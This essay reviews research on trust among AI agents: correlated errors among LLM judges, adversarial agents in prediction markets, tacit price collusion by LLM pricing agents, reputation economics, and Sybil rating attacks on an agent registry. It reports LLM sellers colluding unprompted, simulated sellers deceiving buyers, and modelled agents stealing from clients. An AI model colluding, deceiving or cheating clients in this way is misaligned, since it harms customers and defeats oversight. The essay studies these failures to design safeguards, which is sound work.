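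Telling copies to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, lowered their correlation to 0.44, from 0.60 with uniform instructions, without clearly reducing accuracy. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 among four different small models. Ten traders with that correlation count as 2.2 independent ones, so even mixing models leaves most of the problem unsolved.

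### Do stronger models share errors?

Most of this evidence comes from small models answering two-option questions. The evidence suggests that the leading models of rival companies don't make independent mistakes, so an operator probably can't rely on simply mixing them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice tests and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

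Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in much newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time on one standard test, but their errors had a 0.56 correlation, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Some of these shared errors may be faults in the answer key, since strong models that agree on the right answer will all be marked wrong if the key is wrong.

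In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measured error as the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so two forecasters who both sensibly put an unlikely event at 10% will both be off by 90 points if it occurs. But this also applies to human forecasters, and the Metaculus crowd was far more accurate than any of the three models.

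Shared errors limit the accuracy of a vote among models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Adding weaker models to a group of judges can make the judges' errors more independent, but this is worth doing only if the added models are reasonably accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models made many more mistakes, and on the same test the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly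 less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, about the safety of responses, the mixed group did best.

It remains unclear why models from different companies fail in similar ways. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models preference training, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This does not contradict Begin and colleagues, because the training was brief and they mostly compared copies of one model. Preference training may therefore make a model's copies more alike without making rival models more alike.

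### When most traders are adversaries

Begin and colleagues also told some of the agents to work out the truth and then bet against it. They compared the market with a debate, in which the same kinds of agents read each other's arguments before giving a final answer. With nine honest agents and one adversary, debate was right 74% of the time and the market 68%. Debate was also more accurate with five of each. With one honest agent and nine adversaries, the market was right 60% of the time and debate 44%, which is worse than guessing.

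An agent loses money if its misleading bet fails, but it can make a misleading argument for free and can persuade several honest agents at once. The agents kept their gains and losses from one question to the next, so those that were often right could place larger bets later. This gave accurate traders more influence over the price, much as a good reputation would, without anyone having to look up who they were.

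In one variant, adversaries skipped a bet when the price of the correct answer was already above 0.65, and the market's accuracy with nine adversaries rose from 58% to 75%. Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves. But the researchers programmed the adversaries to hold back, and used the correct answer to determine when they did. The result shows what happens if adversaries give up easily, but is little evidence of whether they would.

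### Sellers that keep prices high

Agents that trade on their own behalf can also harm others by cooperating too closely with each other. Companies have started to let AI set prices. Anthropic had Claude run a small, real shop, and Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

Sellers can keep prices high without ever communicating. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price and 6 at the competitive price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 that week, but if the rival then cuts its own price permanently, both earn 6 a week from then on. Undercutting therefore gains a seller 4 once and loses it 4 every week afterwards, which is worthwhile for a seller that cares only about this week but not for a patient one.

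*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied collusion among sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Nobody told the sellers to collude. The researchers made them patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
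| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| Two patient, one running a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

In their written reasoning, the patient sellers stressed the need to avoid price wars. An earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues suggests that such reasoning affects prices. They inserted worries about a price war into agents' reasoning, reran the market from that point, and saw significantly higher prices, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

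Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion is fragile because real sellers differ in many ways. Some differences broke it up, including pairing a language model with an older kind of learning algorithm. But a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The choice of model also matters. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared nine model families and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in over 98% of rounds. Most of the open models priced below that level, and one, Llama 3.1 8B, often sold at a loss under one of the two prompts. Some weaker models may therefore avoid collusion only because they are bad at setting profitable prices.

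### Published rules and automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested ways to stop collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two AI firms could each make two goods. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm leaving one of the goods to the other. The researchers tried three regimes, with 90 runs of each:

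- With no rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion.
- With a written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions, 44.4% did. For one of the models, GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was worse with the ban than without it.
- With published rules and automatic penalties, 5.6% did.

Under the third regime, a program monitored output for signs of a divided market. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could also earn their way back to good standing. The logic is that penalties deter collusion if

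$$pS \geq \Delta\pi,$$

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* is its expected cost to the firm and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra 100 and the monitor catches it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least 200.

The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty, so the penalties did not work by threat alone. Whether customers benefited is less certain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion with much the same statistics that the program used to detect it, so firms may partly have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered fines. Total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines may explain some of that drop.

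Written instructions can help. Keppo and colleagues found that explicit warnings against collusion did affect their sellers. Using different models did not help in the Cournot market, where mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

The two firms in the experiment also could not leave, an advantage the regulator might not have in an open market. A seller that could close its account and open another would return to the bottom of the scale, where the only penalty is a warning. Escalating penalties therefore require either that sellers cannot easily change identity or that they post a deposit at the start large enough to cover the final penalty.

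### What money at risk can replace

A market can settle bets without identifying the traders, provided they pay in advance. A well-informed minority can also overrule a crowd without being identified. Suppose ten copies of a model share a misconception and push the price of a wrong answer to 0.9, in a market that uses Hanson's rule with *b* = 100. In a vote, a single trader who knows better would lose to them by ten to one. In the market, that trader can spend about 220 on the other answer, which lowers the price of the wrong one to 0.1, and will collect about 439 when the bet is settled. If the copies push the price back up, they give the trader another chance to profit.

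A market corrects a wrong price only if some trader recognizes the error and has money to bet against it. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated markets with language-model traders that could also invest elsewhere. When the outcome was two years away, they put only 17% of their wealth into the market. Paying interest on their bets raised this to 62%. But more money doesn't help if every trader is a copy with the same misconception, because none of them sees a profit in correcting the price.

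The fact that traders have money at risk also does not show how many independent opinions a price reflects, or whether competing sellers are really separate. Shared models can make buyers easier to exploit too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Affonso (2026) in which sellers and platforms learn, without agreeing to, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. If thousands of shoppers use the same model, a sales trick that works on one will probably work on most.

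Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider requiring traders to disclose which model they use. A platform could use settled bets to estimate how correlated the accounts' errors are, without knowing who runs each account. But it would need each account's betting history, and an operator could avoid creating one by opening new accounts for each question. Disclosure would also cover new accounts, if someone could check it.

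## How reputation makes honesty pay

It doesn't matter who trades in a prediction market, because traders pay in advance. Most dealings between strangers lack that protection. Someone who orders old postcards online pays first and learns later whether the cards match the description, and a lawsuit over $15 isn't worth the time. But before ordering, the buyer can look up how the seller treated earlier customers.

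Buyers can learn about the seller from that record, and a seller who cheats risks losing business because of it. Raub called these two effects learning and control. A record can have one without the other. A surgeon whose hands shake can't steady them to avoid losing business, but patients can still learn from the surgeon's results. A fishmonger who could as easily sell fresh fish as stale has no fixed skill for customers to learn about, so the record works mainly by making cheating risky.

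### What a good name has to earn

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing future sales is strong enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court would enforce a promise, that managers placed no value on honesty for its own sake, and that customers told one another about every bad purchase and never forgot one.

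Even then, firms cheat if competition has driven the price down to the cost of making a good product. At that price a firm makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave, and it can profit now by selling a bad product at the same price. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they can't check. Honest firms therefore need a price above cost, so that cheating would lose them future profits. Adam Smith noticed something similar in 1776, when he attributed goldsmiths' high wages to the precious metals customers entrusted to them.

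Let *π* be the premium that a good name earns each period, *G* the one-time gain from cheating, and *δ* the discount factor, which is the value today of 1 due next period. Honesty pays if

$$G < \delta\pi+\delta^2\pi+\delta^3\pi+\dots = \frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta}.$$

Suppose the premium is 10 per period, the discount factor is 0.9 and the gain from cheating is 60. Losing the premium forever costs 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90, so honesty pays. Now suppose a seller who cheats can open a new account, which earns no premium for three periods and the full premium after that. The loss falls to 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 24.4, so cheating pays. A seller who did this repeatedly would collect 70 every four periods (one premium of 10 plus 60 from cheating), while an honest seller's premiums over the same four periods would be worth about 34 after discounting. Honesty would pay again if new accounts earned no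 premium for at least 11 periods.

In a footnote, Klein and Leffler assume that a firm whose customers have abandoned it can't start again in the same industry under a new name.

A price above cost normally attracts competitors, who bring it down. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that he published in revised form in 1983, explained how the premium can survive. Newcomers in his model have no record, so buyers pay them only the price of the worst quality on sale, even if what they deliver is good. Write *c*(*q*) for the cost of good quality, *c*(*q*₀) for the cost of the worst, and *r* for the interest rate per period. The price of good quality is then

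$$p(q) = c(q) + r\,[c(q)-c(q_0)].$$

If good quality costs 100, the worst costs 60 and the interest rate is 10%, the price is 104. An honest newcomer sells a good that cost 100 for 60, losing 40 in the first period. A premium of 4 in every later period is worth exactly 40, so entering the market brings no profit. An established seller who cuts quality saves 40 once but gives up later premiums that are also worth 40. If buyers take three periods to notice instead of one, the seller can save 40 three times before losing any business, so the premium has to rise to about 13.

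### A list of unpaid judgments

The threat works only if the next customer hears about the last one. Neighbours gossip, but long-distance traders need some other way to pass on the news. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled one, with the Champagne fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries in mind. Merchants came to these fairs from distant places and sometimes traded on promises of later delivery. In the model, no two merchants ever meet twice, and nobody sees what happens in other people's deals. A judge with no power to seize goods keeps a list, and each deal goes through these steps:

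1. Each merchant may pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. The victim of a cheat may pay to bring a complaint, but only after having consulted the judge in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge permanently records any refusal.

Nearly every step costs somebody money, so Milgrom and colleagues had to show why merchants would take each one. Merchants consult the judge because those who don't can't complain later, so their partners will cheat them. Victims complain because the damages cover their costs. Cheats pay the damages because nobody will deal honestly with a merchant on the list.

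In the most demanding of their numerical examples, an honest deal earns each side 1, and cheating an honest partner earns 7. Consulting the judge costs ⅓, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. With a discount factor of 0.9, a merchant's future deals are worth ⅔ × 9 = 6 after the judge's fee. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 wipes out the extra profit from cheating and is just worth paying to keep those future deals. The victim receives 3, which covers the complaint. If consulting the judge cost any more, the system would fail.

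The list is also easy to use, because a merchant only has to ask whether a stranger has an unpaid judgment and doesn't need the stranger's full history, or even the name of their last partner. The judge could demand bribes from honest merchants by threatening to add false entries. But the judge earns fees only as long as merchants believe the list, so reputation gives the judge a reason to be honest too.

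Medieval merchants may not have relied on such a system. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), the fairs had no private judges, and a public court heard disputes. The legal scholar Emily Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the wider story of a separate merchants' law a myth that historians have repeatedly refuted. The model is therefore better evidence of how a list of unpaid judgments could keep traders honest than of what kept them honest in Champagne.

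### How much of the record people need to know

A record can work even if many people never see it. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, studied people who help others they may never meet again, and who earn a good name by doing so. Helping costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the recipient. Nowak and Sigmund showed that this kind of cooperation can last only if the chance *q* of knowing the recipient's record satisfies

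$$q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

A simplified case shows where the condition comes from. Suppose people help everyone except those they know to have refused others, and each person is equally often the giver and the recipient. Over one turn in each role, someone who always helps gains *b* and loses *c*. Someone who never helps loses nothing and still gains *b* whenever the giver doesn't know their record, an average of (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping is the better policy if *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *qb* > *c*. If the giver gives up 2 to provide help worth 10 to the recipient, helping is better when givers know the record more than 20% of the time.

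*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (2021) cites an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which participants' willingness to help someone depended on whether that person had a good record.

But if people are judged only by a count of their helpful acts, and every refusal harms their record, they may stop turning away known cheats. Later theorists therefore looked at how a community should judge a refusal. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) discusses eight sets of rules, known as the "leading eight", under which nearly everyone cooperates once everyone has adopted them. Under all eight, a person in good standing can refuse to help someone with a bad record without losing that standing.

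### What a record was worth on eBay

Online marketplaces made sellers' records cheap to keep and free to read. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured how much more buyers would pay a seller with a good record. Coauthor John Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score of more than 2,000, with a single negative rating. He paired similar lots, and a random draw decided which lot in each pair he sold under his usual name and which he sold through one of seven new accounts that began with no ratings. He provided the same service under every name, so if buyers paid more when he used his usual one, they were paying for its record.

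Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.23 on a lot that sold for $14.99. The established name also sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new accounts. The 8.1% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to almost 19%. Some of the premium may have come from loyal customers. Counting each bidder once per lot, people who had already left feedback for Swanson made up 24% of the bidders on lots sold under his established name and 11% on the new accounts' lots.

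A seller who takes $15 and ships nothing gains as much as the 8% premium on 12 honest sales. Swanson listed dozens of lots a week, so he could earn that much in premiums in about a week and keep earning it for years. A seller who trades a few times a year has much less reason to protect a good name. Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether the premium was high enough to keep sellers honest, partly because they didn't know how often a seller could cheat before losing the premium.

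Their second experiment suggests that the first few complaints may do a new seller very little harm. They gave some of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and compared them with clean accounts in 35 more pairs of lots. The clean accounts sold 16 lots and the others 14, and buyers showed no sign of offering the others less. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Resnick and colleagues suspected that most buyers never saw the complaints, because eBay's listings then showed only positive ratings minus negative ones, and buyers had to click through to see the details.

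An eBay seller's past ratings can help buyers judge the risk of a bad sale. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller had none before, compared with 2.5% if the seller already had one.

### Ratings that flatter and sellers that leave

Buyers on eBay gave sellers a negative rating only about 1% of the time. Most sellers probably did behave well, but some unhappy customers kept quiet. Buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who complained risked a complaint in return. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) reports that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it. One buyer told Friedman and Resnick that, after a mix-up, the seller sent a cheque for more than the item's price and asked the buyer not to post a negative comment.

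Besides paying for silence, as that seller did, sellers can pay for praise. Resnick and colleagues incidentally showed how easy it is to fake a rating. They used fictitious buyer accounts to buy postcards from the new seller accounts and leave complaints. A dishonest seller could buy from itself in the same way and leave glowing reviews.

Even an accurate record does little to deter a seller who is about to leave from cheating. In the example with a premium of 10, a seller who plans to trade for only three more periods has three premiums to lose, worth 24.4. The seller who can recover under a new name after three periods loses the same amount, and it is again less than the 60 from cheating. Shapiro describes a "fly-by-night" strategy, in which the seller cuts quality, collects the high price for as long as the old record supports it, and then disappears. Buyers get no warning from the ratings,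 because these still describe the seller's earlier conduct.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Changing one's name may take only a few keystrokes on the internet, while in ordinary life it is slow and leaves traces. Friedman and Resnick asked how such easy name changes affect cooperation. In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the cheat gets 2. If neither does, both get nothing. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but any player can take a new name for free and look just like a real newcomer.

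If players can't change their names, they can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else, including newcomers. This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

The remedy is to make being new unpleasant. Suppose newcomers have to cooperate in their first round while established players take advantage of them. A player who cheats gets 2 instead of 1, but under a new name will probably get −1 instead of 1 in the next round. The gain is 1 and the likely loss is 2, so cheating is worthwhile only for players with less than an even chance of still being there in the next round. Honest newcomers are exploited too, which is wasteful because an exploited newcomer and an established player get 1 between them instead of 2.

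To treat newcomers more kindly, players could trust them all until anyone cheats, and then stop cooperating altogether. In theory, everyone would cooperate for fear of setting off the collapse, but a single malicious player or mistyped key would end cooperation for good. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with a small rate of such disruptions, no equilibrium does substantially better than making newcomers accept poor treatment at first.

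One example comes from an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months. Once this came out, many parents stopped posting, and the members agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents of premature babies. The new suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

Entry fees are an alternative to dues. In the earlier example, the seller gained 60 by cheating and lost only 24.4, so a charge of about 36 for each new account would make honesty pay again. A fee only transfers money, whereas a deliberately tedious registration process wastes everyone's time. But a fee high enough to deter a determined cheat may also keep out honest people who expect to gain little from joining. Deposits for AI agents raise the same problem.

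Friedman and Resnick proposed a certificate that each person can get only once for a given marketplace or group of forums. Encryption would keep it separate from the person's real name, so someone in an AIDS support group could stay anonymous but not shed a bad record. The issuer has to make sure that nobody gets two, and a registry of AI agents would need to do the same.

### One party with many names

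Dues and fees deal with people who use one name after another, whereas in a Sybil attack someone uses many at once. The computer scientist John Douceur introduced the term in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have nearly equal computing resources. Hanson's market rule protects against extra accounts, but reputation scores don't, because one account's praise can raise another's score.

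*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) reviews attempts to build reputation scores that resist Sybil attacks. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful symmetric reputation function is safe from these attacks. A symmetric function calculates everyone's score purely from the pattern of who rated whom and gives no account a special role.

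The proof works by copying the whole community. Suppose a site has 100 accounts, and the most trusted belongs to a plumber. An attacker creates 100 fake accounts and has them rate one another in the same pattern as the real ones. The fake plumber now has the same position among the fake accounts as the real plumber has among the real ones. A function that depends only on the pattern of ratings must therefore give both the same score.

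This result does not apply to asymmetric functions, which start from an account that the person asking already trusts, often their own. One such function, maximum flow, treats trust like water in pipes. Suppose Carl has done five hours of work for Beth, and Dan has done two hours for Carl. If Beth has no other link to Dan, her score for him is 2, because only 2 can pass through the narrower pipe. Dan can create 100 accounts that praise one another, but Beth's trust reaches them only through Dan's link to Carl, so none can score more than 2.

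But all 100 of Dan's accounts can score 2. If Beth and her friends do two hours of work for any account with that score, Dan's accounts can collect 200 hours in return for his two. Stannat and colleagues therefore argue that a test of a reputation system should add up what all the fake accounts gain and compare the total with the real work behind them. They set out conditions under which this ratio stays bounded, so that an attacker who wants unlimited work from others has to contribute unlimited work too. They don't address which of these systems also give people enough reason to cooperate.

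Starting from trusted accounts also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A newcomer who has not yet worked for anyone connected to Beth scores zero with her, just like a fake account with no link to Carl, and has to do some work for others before Beth has any reason to return the favour.

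## Reputation for agents that can be copied and replaced

An operator can shed an AI agent's bad record more easily than an eBay seller can shed their own, and can also keep a good record while changing the agent behind it. A record can still restrain the agent if it brings in enough business and winning that business back with a new account would take long enough.

### What a trusted agent can steal

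In the earlier example, a seller gained 60 by cheating, whatever its reputation. But an agent that handles other people's money can gain more by cheating the more they trust it. For example, a payments agent with a thousand clients can empty a thousand accounts.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that chooses in each period whether to do the work for a fee or steal what it can and restart with a poor record. The record has both a score and a length, because clients rely more on a high score after hundreds of jobs than on the same score after three. A better score and a longer record both bring in more business. A better reputation therefore increases the future fees the agent would lose by cheating, but it also increases the amount the agent could steal.

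The simplest version of the model compares the two choices for a single period, using six quantities:

- *v* is the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in that period.
- *θ* is the share of *v* that the agent could steal.
- *f* is the honest agent's fee, as a share of *v*.
- *κ*S is the stake, a deposit set as a share of *v*, which the agent forfeits if it cheats.
- *a* is what each unit of the stake would have earned elsewhere during the period.
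- *κ*R is the fixed cost of starting again after cheating.

Leaving aside the cost of doing the work well, an honest agent earns (*f* − *aκ*S)*v*. A cheat gets (*θ* − *κ*S)*v* − *κ*R. Cheating therefore pays at once if

$$\kappa_S < \frac{\theta-f-\kappa_R/v}{1-a}.$$

Suppose the agent can steal half of the business it handles, the fee is 5%, the deposit could have earned 2% elsewhere and restarting is free. Honest work then pays more than stealing if the deposit exceeds 0.45/0.98, or about 46%, of the business handled. If the agent handles 1,000 and has deposited 400, stealing 500 and losing the deposit gains it 100, while honest work gains it 42, which is the fee of 50 less the 8 the deposit could have earned. With a deposit of 500, stealing gains it nothing and honest work gains it 40.

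When restarting is free, the threshold is the same for every agent. If restarting cost 100, the threshold would fall to about 36% for an agent handling 1,000. An agent handling 200 could steal only 100, which is no more than the cost of restarting, so it would need no stake. Fixed costs such as entry fees restrain small agents better than large ones, so Gatta and colleagues calculate the threshold for the most trusted agent, which handles the most business.

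A stake, like the pledges that Raub modelled, can restrain even an agent that will disappear tomorrow. But somebody has to establish that the agent cheated, which Raub's model assumes will happen.

### When future business is enough

The 46% threshold accounts only for the current period. In the full model, an agent also compares the future fees it would lose with what it could earn after a restart, so a patient agent may stay honest with a smaller stake or none.

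The calculation is easiest when records change so slowly that an agent's business stays about the same for a very long time. Assume that the agent that handles 1,000 has no stake and a discount factor of 0.95. If it stays honest, its fees of 50 per period are worth 50/0.05 = 1,000 in total. If it cheats, it gets 500 now and restarts as a newcomer. If newcomers attract business of 10 per period, stealing half of that every time is worth another 95. That makes 595, so the agent earns more by staying honest. If newcomers attract 100 per period, the later thefts are worth 950 and the agent earns more by cheating. With these numbers, the agent stays honest only if it handles more than 19 times as much business as a newcomer.

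An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 values the same stream of fees at only 250, less than the 500 it could steal today. For this agent, a better reputation makes matters worse. Each extra 100 of business adds 50 to what it can steal and only 25 to the value of staying honest. In general, when records change slowly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation if

$$\theta(1-\beta) > f,$$

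where *β* is the discount factor. With a fee of 5% and half the business within reach, the switch comes at *β* = 0.9. When records change faster, Gatta and colleagues found numerically that a better reputation may increase temptation for some agents and reduce it for others.

An agent is more patient, meaning its discount factor is closer to 1, when clients arrive more often, because the next fee is then only minutes away. But once its operator plans to retire it, even a busy agent no longer has this reason to protect its record, like any seller about to leave.

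In the model, a cheat may also do better by keeping its old account than by starting afresh, because the account retains its long record despite a bad rating. In the numerical results, cheating was generally worthwhile for fewer agents when they had to restart from nothing than when they could keep part of their record. A platform that averages one report of theft with a thousand good ratings may therefore punish the thief less than a forced restart would.

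### What stakes cost honest agents

A stake at the 46% threshold would cost the agent that handles 1,000 about 9 per period in lost earnings, or 18% of its fee. The cost grows with the return available elsewhere. If the deposit could earn 12% per period, a stake of half the business would cost 6% of that business, more than the 5% fee, so honest work would lose money. Gatta and colleagues did not analyse such extreme stakes, but suggest that they could be counterproductive by making honest work less attractive. Paying interest on deposits would reduce the problem.

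Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. In the model, an agent that puts in more effort gets a better score, which brings in more business. If the agent has to lock up more money to accept that business, the business is worth less, and the agent has less reason to make the effort. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

Reducing what the agent can steal may be cheaper. A proposed blockchain standard called ERC-8183 holds a client's payment in escrow until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work, though the client then has to trust the evaluator. If such an arrangement cut the share the agent could steal from 50% to 10%, the one-period threshold would fall from 46% to about 5%.

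### Deposits and ratings in simulated markets

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings alone with ratings plus a deposit. All the buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Sellers privately chose the quality of their goods and then advertised them, truthfully or not. Buyers saw a seller's past ratings but discovered the true quality only after paying. In the version with deposits, sellers could attach one to an advertisement, and a buyer who received worse goods than promised could pay a small fee to claim it.

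Suppose a good product costs 6 to make, a bad one costs 2, and either sells for 10 if the seller advertises it as good. An honest sale earns 4 and a dishonest one earns 8. If the seller has put down a deposit of 5 and loses it when the buyer makes a claim, a dishonest sale earns only 3. The buyer will make a claim if the fee is less than 5, so the platform does not have to look for lies itself.

Lei and colleagues found that sellers exploited the market that relied on ratings alone, and that deposits reduced deception. Deposits also remained more effective than ratings when messages about financial trouble pressured sellers to cheat. But the simulated platform always had accurate information about whether a claim was true. A real platform could have this for a product's weight, but not for the soundness of legal advice.

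*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reputation against other ways of encouraging cooperation, using six models and four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. None of the models cooperated when they played a game only once. Repeating the game with the same partner increased cooperation, but cooperation fell sharply when partners changed each round, even though players could see their new partners' histories.

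Contracts and mediators worked best. If both players agree that anyone who exploits a cooperator must pay the victim 2, exploitation earns 1 instead of 3. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so neither player needs to know the other's past. A mediator plays for anyone who delegates their decision to it, following a plan published in advance that can depend on who else delegates. Both arrangements need someone to enforce the payment or carry out the plan.

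Reputation did better in an experiment with free-form gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that self-interested agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) could sustain cooperation if they read one another's messages about a partner before deciding how to act. Gossip helps only if the agents spreading it are honest and independent, and neither can be assumed when one operator can run many accounts.

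### The first large registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on public blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. Each agent gets an identity token, and clients can publish ratings that anyone can read. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but that part was not yet running when Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

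| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers showing coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

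Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of all the agents.

Xiong and colleagues identified suspicious reviewers by tracing which account had first sent each of them money and grouping those who shared a source. This evidence is indirect, because one account can fund unrelated people. But the largest groups also behaved like automated campaigns, moving from agent to agent and leaving the same scores with the same labels. Among agents that had both suspicious and other feedback, the suspicious ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

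The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account. Reviewers don't have to prove they bought anything, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each of the three chains contained no evidence that the reviewer had paid or used the agent. A rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

A single rating can also have an almost unlimited effect. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and individual ratings can be enormous positive or negative numbers. To move an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *τ*, an attacker submits one rating of

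$$(n+1)\tau-nm.$$

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would help less than it seems, because the typical agent needed only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

The standard's designers warned against using unfiltered averages and expected other services to select trustworthy reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. They recommend tying ratings to verified payments, replacing the average with a median, and limiting the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder. A median would be much harder to manipulate because an attacker would need to control about half of the ratings.

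These figures cover the registry's first few months, when little money was at stake. On Base, the typical agent had received only 70 cents in payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace. The results are strong evidence against free, unverified ratings, which would probably fail for human sellers too. They don't show whether a better-designed record could work for agents.

### The argument that agents cannot support a reputation

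Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that better design won't be enough to make reputation work for language-model agents, because the agents lack what reputation needs. They list eight preconditions for reputation.

| Precondition | What it requires | What they think goes wrong with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Past ratings belong to the party that acts now | The name can stay while everything behind it changes |
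| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Model updates and new instructions alter behaviour |
| Iteration | The same party expects to deal again | The operator may replace the agent between jobs |
| Memory | The agent and the community both remember | Someone can erase or edit the agent's memory |
| Observability | Others can see what the agent does, or hear reliable reports | Good conduct under observation may not continue elsewhere |
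| Sanction sensitivity | A bad record costs enough to change conduct | Losing business does not change the model's weights |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | A new copy costs almost nothing |
| Social learning | Others see a punishment and take warning | Agents do not share experience the way a community does |

They trace these failures to four features of agents: their parts can be replaced, others can rewrite their persona, their memory is separate from the model's fixed weights, and they are easy to copy.

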